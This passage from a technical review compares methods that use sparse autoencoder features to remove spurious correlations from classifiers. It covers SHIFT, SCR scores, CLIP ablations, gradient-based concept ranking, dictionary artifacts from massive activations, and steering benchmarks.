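The objection applies more to the test than to the method. Deleting pronouns requires knowing beforehand that gender is the problem, whereas the judge in SHIFT can discover this by looking at the influential features. SAEs in later layers also worked without the embedding, although their features may still have responded to the same few words.

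Karvonen and colleagues also used a dataset of Amazon reviews, in which the two overlapping properties are the type of product and whether the review is positive, and report that their main findings held. This is a somewhat harder test because no small set of pronouns gives the answer, but words such as "excellent" still reveal a lot. A pronoun in a biography might be comparable to a bright green dot in an image, so success with the biographies is weaker evidence about an artifact with no distinct shape, such as scanner brightness.

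### Recovery and the number of features ablated

The spurious correlation removal (SCR) score grew out of an attempt by Karvonen and colleagues to automate SHIFT, before they included the score in SAEBench. In one version, they rank features by their effect on the biased classifier, and a language model replaces the human judge. In the other, they rank features by their effect on a separate gender probe:

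$$I_k = (n_k \cdot w)\,(\bar a_k^{+} - \bar a_k^{-})$$

Here $w$ is the probe's weight vector, and the second factor is the difference between the feature's average activations for the two genders. This score resembles the earlier effect estimate, but it measures the feature's effect on a detector rather than on the classifier that the researchers want to correct. It works well if the probe and the classifier rely on similar directions for gender. Otherwise, it can fail in the same way as any other choice based on detection.

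The table gives the best accuracies Karvonen and colleagues obtained with any of their SAEs. For Gemma, they reversed the task, removing profession to improve the prediction of gender, because their biased classifiers had mostly learned profession.

| Model and professions | Property to keep | Accuracy on it, before | After | Accuracy on the removed property, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
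| Pythia, professor/nurse | Profession | 72% | 91% | 77% | 52% |
| Pythia, architect/journalist | Profession | 63% | 88% | 86% | 53% |
| Gemma, professor/nurse | Gender | 64% | 83% | 86% | 65% |
| Gemma, architect/journalist | Gender | 69% | 94% | 80% | 55% |

Marks and colleagues had trained a Gemma classifier on the same two professions, and theirs relied mostly on gender. Karvonen and colleagues found that training settings such as the batch size affected whether a classifier learned profession or gender. Researchers therefore have to measure how much each classifier relies on gender, even when the data and the underlying model are the same.

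These accuracies are a best case, and a later study got far lower scores. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, combined eight SAEs trained on Pythia-70M, using either bagging or boosting. Bagging pools SAEs that differ only in their random starting values, while boosting trains each new SAE on the reconstruction error left by the earlier ones. For comparison, they trained a single SAE with as many features as the eight together. They ablated the 20 features with the highest scores for gender and averaged the results over five runs.

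| Professions | Single large SAE | Bagging | Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor/nurse | 0.047 | 0.021 | 0.066 |
| Architect/journalist | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.013 |
| Surgeon/psychologist | 0.037 | 0.014 | 0.045 |
| Attorney/teacher | 0.021 | 0.003 | 0.029 |

The best of these ablations recovered less than 7% of the lost accuracy. Boosting had the highest average in every row, but its confidence intervals overlap with those of the single large SAE, so the fact that all three methods recovered so little matters more than their order.

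The number of ablated features may explain part of this. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that bagging scored lowest because the pooled SAEs contain more than 20 similar gender features. If each of the eight SAEs had ten equally important gender features, the pool would have 80, and ablating 20 would remove only a quarter of the effect. If one of these SAEs were used alone, ablating its ten gender features would remove the whole effect. The ranking of the methods stayed similar when Gadgil and colleagues ablated more features.

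Karvonen and colleagues did not find an ideal number of features to ablate either. They increased the number until different SAEs had clearly different scores, which took more features in the larger model than in the smaller one. Ablating too few features leaves part of the artifact behind, and ablating too many eventually removes core evidence. An SCR score is therefore hard to interpret without the number of features ablated, and Chanin's audit raised further doubts about the metric. The two studies also used different SAEs, so the number of features can't account for the whole difference between their results.

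### Activity-based selection in CLIP

In the CLIP study described at the start, Joseph and colleagues chose features by how active they were. Besides Waterbirds, they used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. CLIP had to predict whether each person was male or female, and blond hair was the artifact.

The team ablated one layer at a time, and the table shows the best layer under each of two selection rules. The team tried to keep both accuracies high under the strict rule and accepted a small loss in the other groups under the relaxed rule.

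| Dataset and rule | Best layer | Overall accuracy, before and after | Worst group, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, strict | 7 | 92.78% → 93.61% | 77.78% → 81.11% |
| CelebA, relaxed | 9 | 92.78% → 94.72% | 77.78% → 86.67% |
| Waterbirds, strict | 2 | 68.81% → 68.99% | 22.43% → 24.61% |
| Waterbirds, relaxed | 5 | 68.81% → 70.07% | 22.43% → 36.60% |

In these four settings, worst-group accuracy rose without any loss of overall accuracy. Results were worse in other settings. With one SAE in the first layer, for example, overall accuracy on Waterbirds rose to 69.42% while worst-group accuracy fell to 20.25%.

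On CelebA, the strict rule raised worst-group accuracy from 77.78% to 81.11%. These percentages fit a group of 180 people, so the gain is only six more correct answers. It was also the best result among 58 combinations of layer and SAE, so it overstates the gain from a typical combination. Still, ablating random features under the same rule never improved worst-group accuracy on CelebA, and the relaxed rule's 16 additional correct answers are harder to attribute to luck.

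Joseph and colleagues suggest that spread-out artifacts such as backgrounds are easier to remove in early layers, before they mix with other information, and that local artifacts such as hair are easier to remove in later layers. Two datasets are too few to test this, especially because the best layer for Waterbirds changed with the rule.

Activity-based selection worked much better against typographic attacks, in which somebody writes a misleading word on a picture. CLIP may classify a photograph as a tiger because it has "tiger" written across it. Joseph and colleagues added such words to ordinary photographs and selected features by comparing their activity with and without the words. They also included features whose directions were similar to those of the selected ones, to catch any that the first search had missed. They then zeroed 495 of the 49,152 features in the last layer.

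Accuracy on three sets of attacked images rose from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%, while accuracy on normal photographs fell by 0.7 percentage points. An existing defense that adds a learned token to CLIP's text input reached 73%, 66% and 83%. Combining the two gave 73%, 67% and 88%.

Several differences could explain why the same selection rule worked so much better here. The photographs came with and without the added words, so a feature could not qualify just by responding to something correlated with writing. The team also ablated hundreds of features, and these were in the last layer, where little of the network remains to carry the signal another way. A feature that detects an artifact can be a good target when the experiment rules out the other causes of failure.

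### Ranking concepts by the classifier's mistakes

*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth et al., 2026) uses the gradient to look for unlabeled artifacts. The method needs a trained classifier and images with ordinary class labels, and it leaves the classifier's weights unchanged.

The researchers cut small patches from the images that the network assigned to a class. They used non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions, with no negative values. This gave ten such directions, or concepts, per class on Waterbirds and CelebA. For images the network misclassified, they then moved each activation a step in the direction that would correct the prediction fastest.

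For the waterbird class, a false negative is a waterbird that the network called a landbird, and a false positive is a landbird that it called a waterbird. If the network relies on water, the correcting step should often add the water concept to a false negative and remove it from a false positive. The score for concept $k$ is

$$S_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(E_k^{\text{FN}} + E_k^{\text{FP}}\right)$$

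where $E_k^{\text{FN}}$ is the share of false negatives in which the step switches the concept on, minus the share in which it switches the concept off. $E_k^{\text{FP}}$ is the same with on and off exchanged. If the step switches the water concept on in 8 of 10 false negatives and off in 6 of 10 false positives, and never does the reverse, the score is 0.7. Vitry and colleagues suppressed every concept with a score above 0.55.

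For a linear readout with two classes, the gradient of the usual training loss always lies along $r$, and only its length and sign depend on the image. A concept therefore gets a high score if adding it pushes the readout towards the class, and if it tends to be missing from false negatives and present in false positives. Core evidence for waterbirds can also push the readout towards "waterbird", but it is less likely to be missing from false negatives, because those images show real waterbirds.

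For CelebA, the team reversed Joseph and colleagues' task, so the classifier had to recognize blond hair and gender was the artifact. The table shows averages over ten training runs. Random suppression removed the same number of concepts.

| Dataset and intervention | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, none | 82.1% | 45.9% |
| Waterbirds, high-scoring concepts suppressed | 86.4% | 63.8% |
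| Waterbirds, random concepts suppressed | 84.8% | 43.7% |
| CelebA, none | 95.3% | 43.4% |
| CelebA, high-scoring concepts suppressed | 94.9% | 53.8% |
| CelebA, random concepts suppressed | 94.1% | 45.4% |

Worst-group accuracy rose by 17.9 percentage points on Waterbirds and 10.4 on CelebA. The Waterbirds result is more convincing because random suppression did not help there. On CelebA, random suppression gave such variable results, with a reported uncertainty of 17.9 points, that the comparison can't establish whether the choice of concepts mattered. However, the team used the settings it had tuned on Waterbirds, so the CelebA gain did not come from tuning on CelebA.

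The selected concepts were poor detectors of gender. Vitry and colleagues measured how well each concept matched an attribute with the Matthews correlation coefficient, whose absolute value runs from 0 for no association to 1 for perfect agreement. On Waterbirds, the selected concepts' average coefficient with the background was 0.39, compared with 0.15 for other concepts. On CelebA, the averages with gender were 0.16 and 0.12, and no concept exceeded 0.4.

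When the team looked at the patches, the CelebA concepts seemed to represent features such as the length and shape of hair, lips, and eye make-up. Each of these carries a little information about gender. A search for the best gender detector would probably have missed them, although suppressing them coincided with a large gain. But the core evidence is also in the hair, so a concept that responds to long blond hair may combine that evidence with information about gender.

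On digits whose color usually matched their label, suppression did not reliably help and sometimes lowered worst-group accuracy. Vitry and colleagues think the color directions also carried information about the digit's shape, so removing the artifact removed core evidence too.

Retraining methods that use group labels do much better. For two of these methods, Vitry and colleagues cite worst-group accuracies of 91.4% and 92.9% on Waterbirds, with a larger network, and 88.9% and 88.3% on CelebA. The gradient method also needs enough mistakes to examine, and these may be hard to find if the available images share the training set's bias.

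The gains are larger than those in CLIP under the strict rule, but this does not show that ranking by effect is better than ranking by activity, because the networks, tasks and ways of finding concepts all differed. A fair comparison would rank the features of one biased classifier both ways, then ablate the same number from each list.

### Large ablation effects that come from the dictionary

Effect-based selection assumes that a large ablation effect reveals something about the network. This assumption can fail when a single direction dominates the activations.

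In the middle layers of the language models that *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* studied, this direction held 70% to 99.9% of the variance. An SAE can represent this direction with a single feature or with several features whose other parts cancel out. Suppose the activation is $(12, 0)$, and the SAE rebuilds it from two features with directions $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, -0.8)$, each with an activation of 10:

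$$10\,(0.6,\; 0.8) + 10\,(0.6,\; -0.8) = (12,\; 0)$$

Zeroing the first feature leaves $(6, -8)$, which halves the first number but also changes the second from 0 to −8. The readout may respond strongly to the −8, which would make the feature seem very important.

Another training run may build the same sum from different directions. In five strongly affected models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 features with the largest ablation effects had no counterpart in a second SAE, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Features that combine to rebuild the dominant direction made up about 1% of each dictionary. Removing only the parts of the top features that lay outside the dominant direction reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage in the four models tested, which supports the cancellation explanation.

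These features are unreliable, but not necessarily unspecific. The experiments measured damage to a language model's next-word predictions and did not test whether the features would also have large effects on one class score. The problem was confined to the top of the ranking. Across whole dictionaries, features with larger effects were slightly more likely to reappear in another run.

SHIFT probably avoided most of this problem. The two Gemma models in the study did not have it, including Gemma-2-2B, which Marks and colleagues used. For Pythia, Marks and colleagues trained SAEs with a penalty on the total size of the feature activations. With such SAEs, at least 95% of the top features reappeared between runs in all eight models tested, probably because several partly cancelling features need larger total activations than one well-aligned feature.

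The study found two remedies for other SAEs. The first removes the dominant direction before training the SAE and adds it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of top features that reappeared to between 73% and 99.5%. The second excludes features aligned with that direction from the ranking, which requires no retraining.

Image networks may need the same precautions. The study cites Darcet and colleagues, who found that vision transformers use some background patches for internal calculations, and that these patches have unusually large activations. On Waterbirds, features from such patches could look like background features for reasons unrelated to land or water. Comparing paired images should help, because a feature with the same activation in both images gets an estimated effect of zero, even if removing it would do a lot of damage.

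### Detecting, steering and discovering

Researchers can compare detection and control more directly in text generation, where they can test the same methods on both. The benchmark *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) does this for two small Gemma models. Simple methods, such as the difference between average activations, were best at detecting concepts. Prompting was best at steering the text towards a concept, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs were not competitive at either task.

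Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* that poor feature selection explains much of the weak steering. They gave each feature an input score, for how well it captures a pattern in the model's input, and an output score, for how clearly it affects the model's output. Few features scored highly on both. Leaving out features with low output scores made steering with SAEs two to three times as effective, close to methods trained with labels.

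This supports choosing features by their effects, although Bhalla and colleagues tested steering that adds a concept instead of removing one. For a classifier, the closest equivalent of the output score is a feature's effect on the class score, measured on images that contain the artifact.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) interpret the mixed record of SAEs differently. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, they argue that the negative results mostly concern concepts researchers had already specified, and that SAEs are more useful for finding concepts nobody had thought of.

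SHIFT fits both parts of this argument. Its judge did not need to know about gender in advance, and once gender was known, deleting a few kinds of words worked about as well as SHIFT. The defense against typographic attacks fits less well, because Joseph and colleagues knew the artifact from the start and their SAE still came close to a specialized method. But they had photographs with and without the added words, and could have used these pairs to compute a direction for written text without an SAE. They did not report that comparison, so the experiment does not show whether the SAE was needed.
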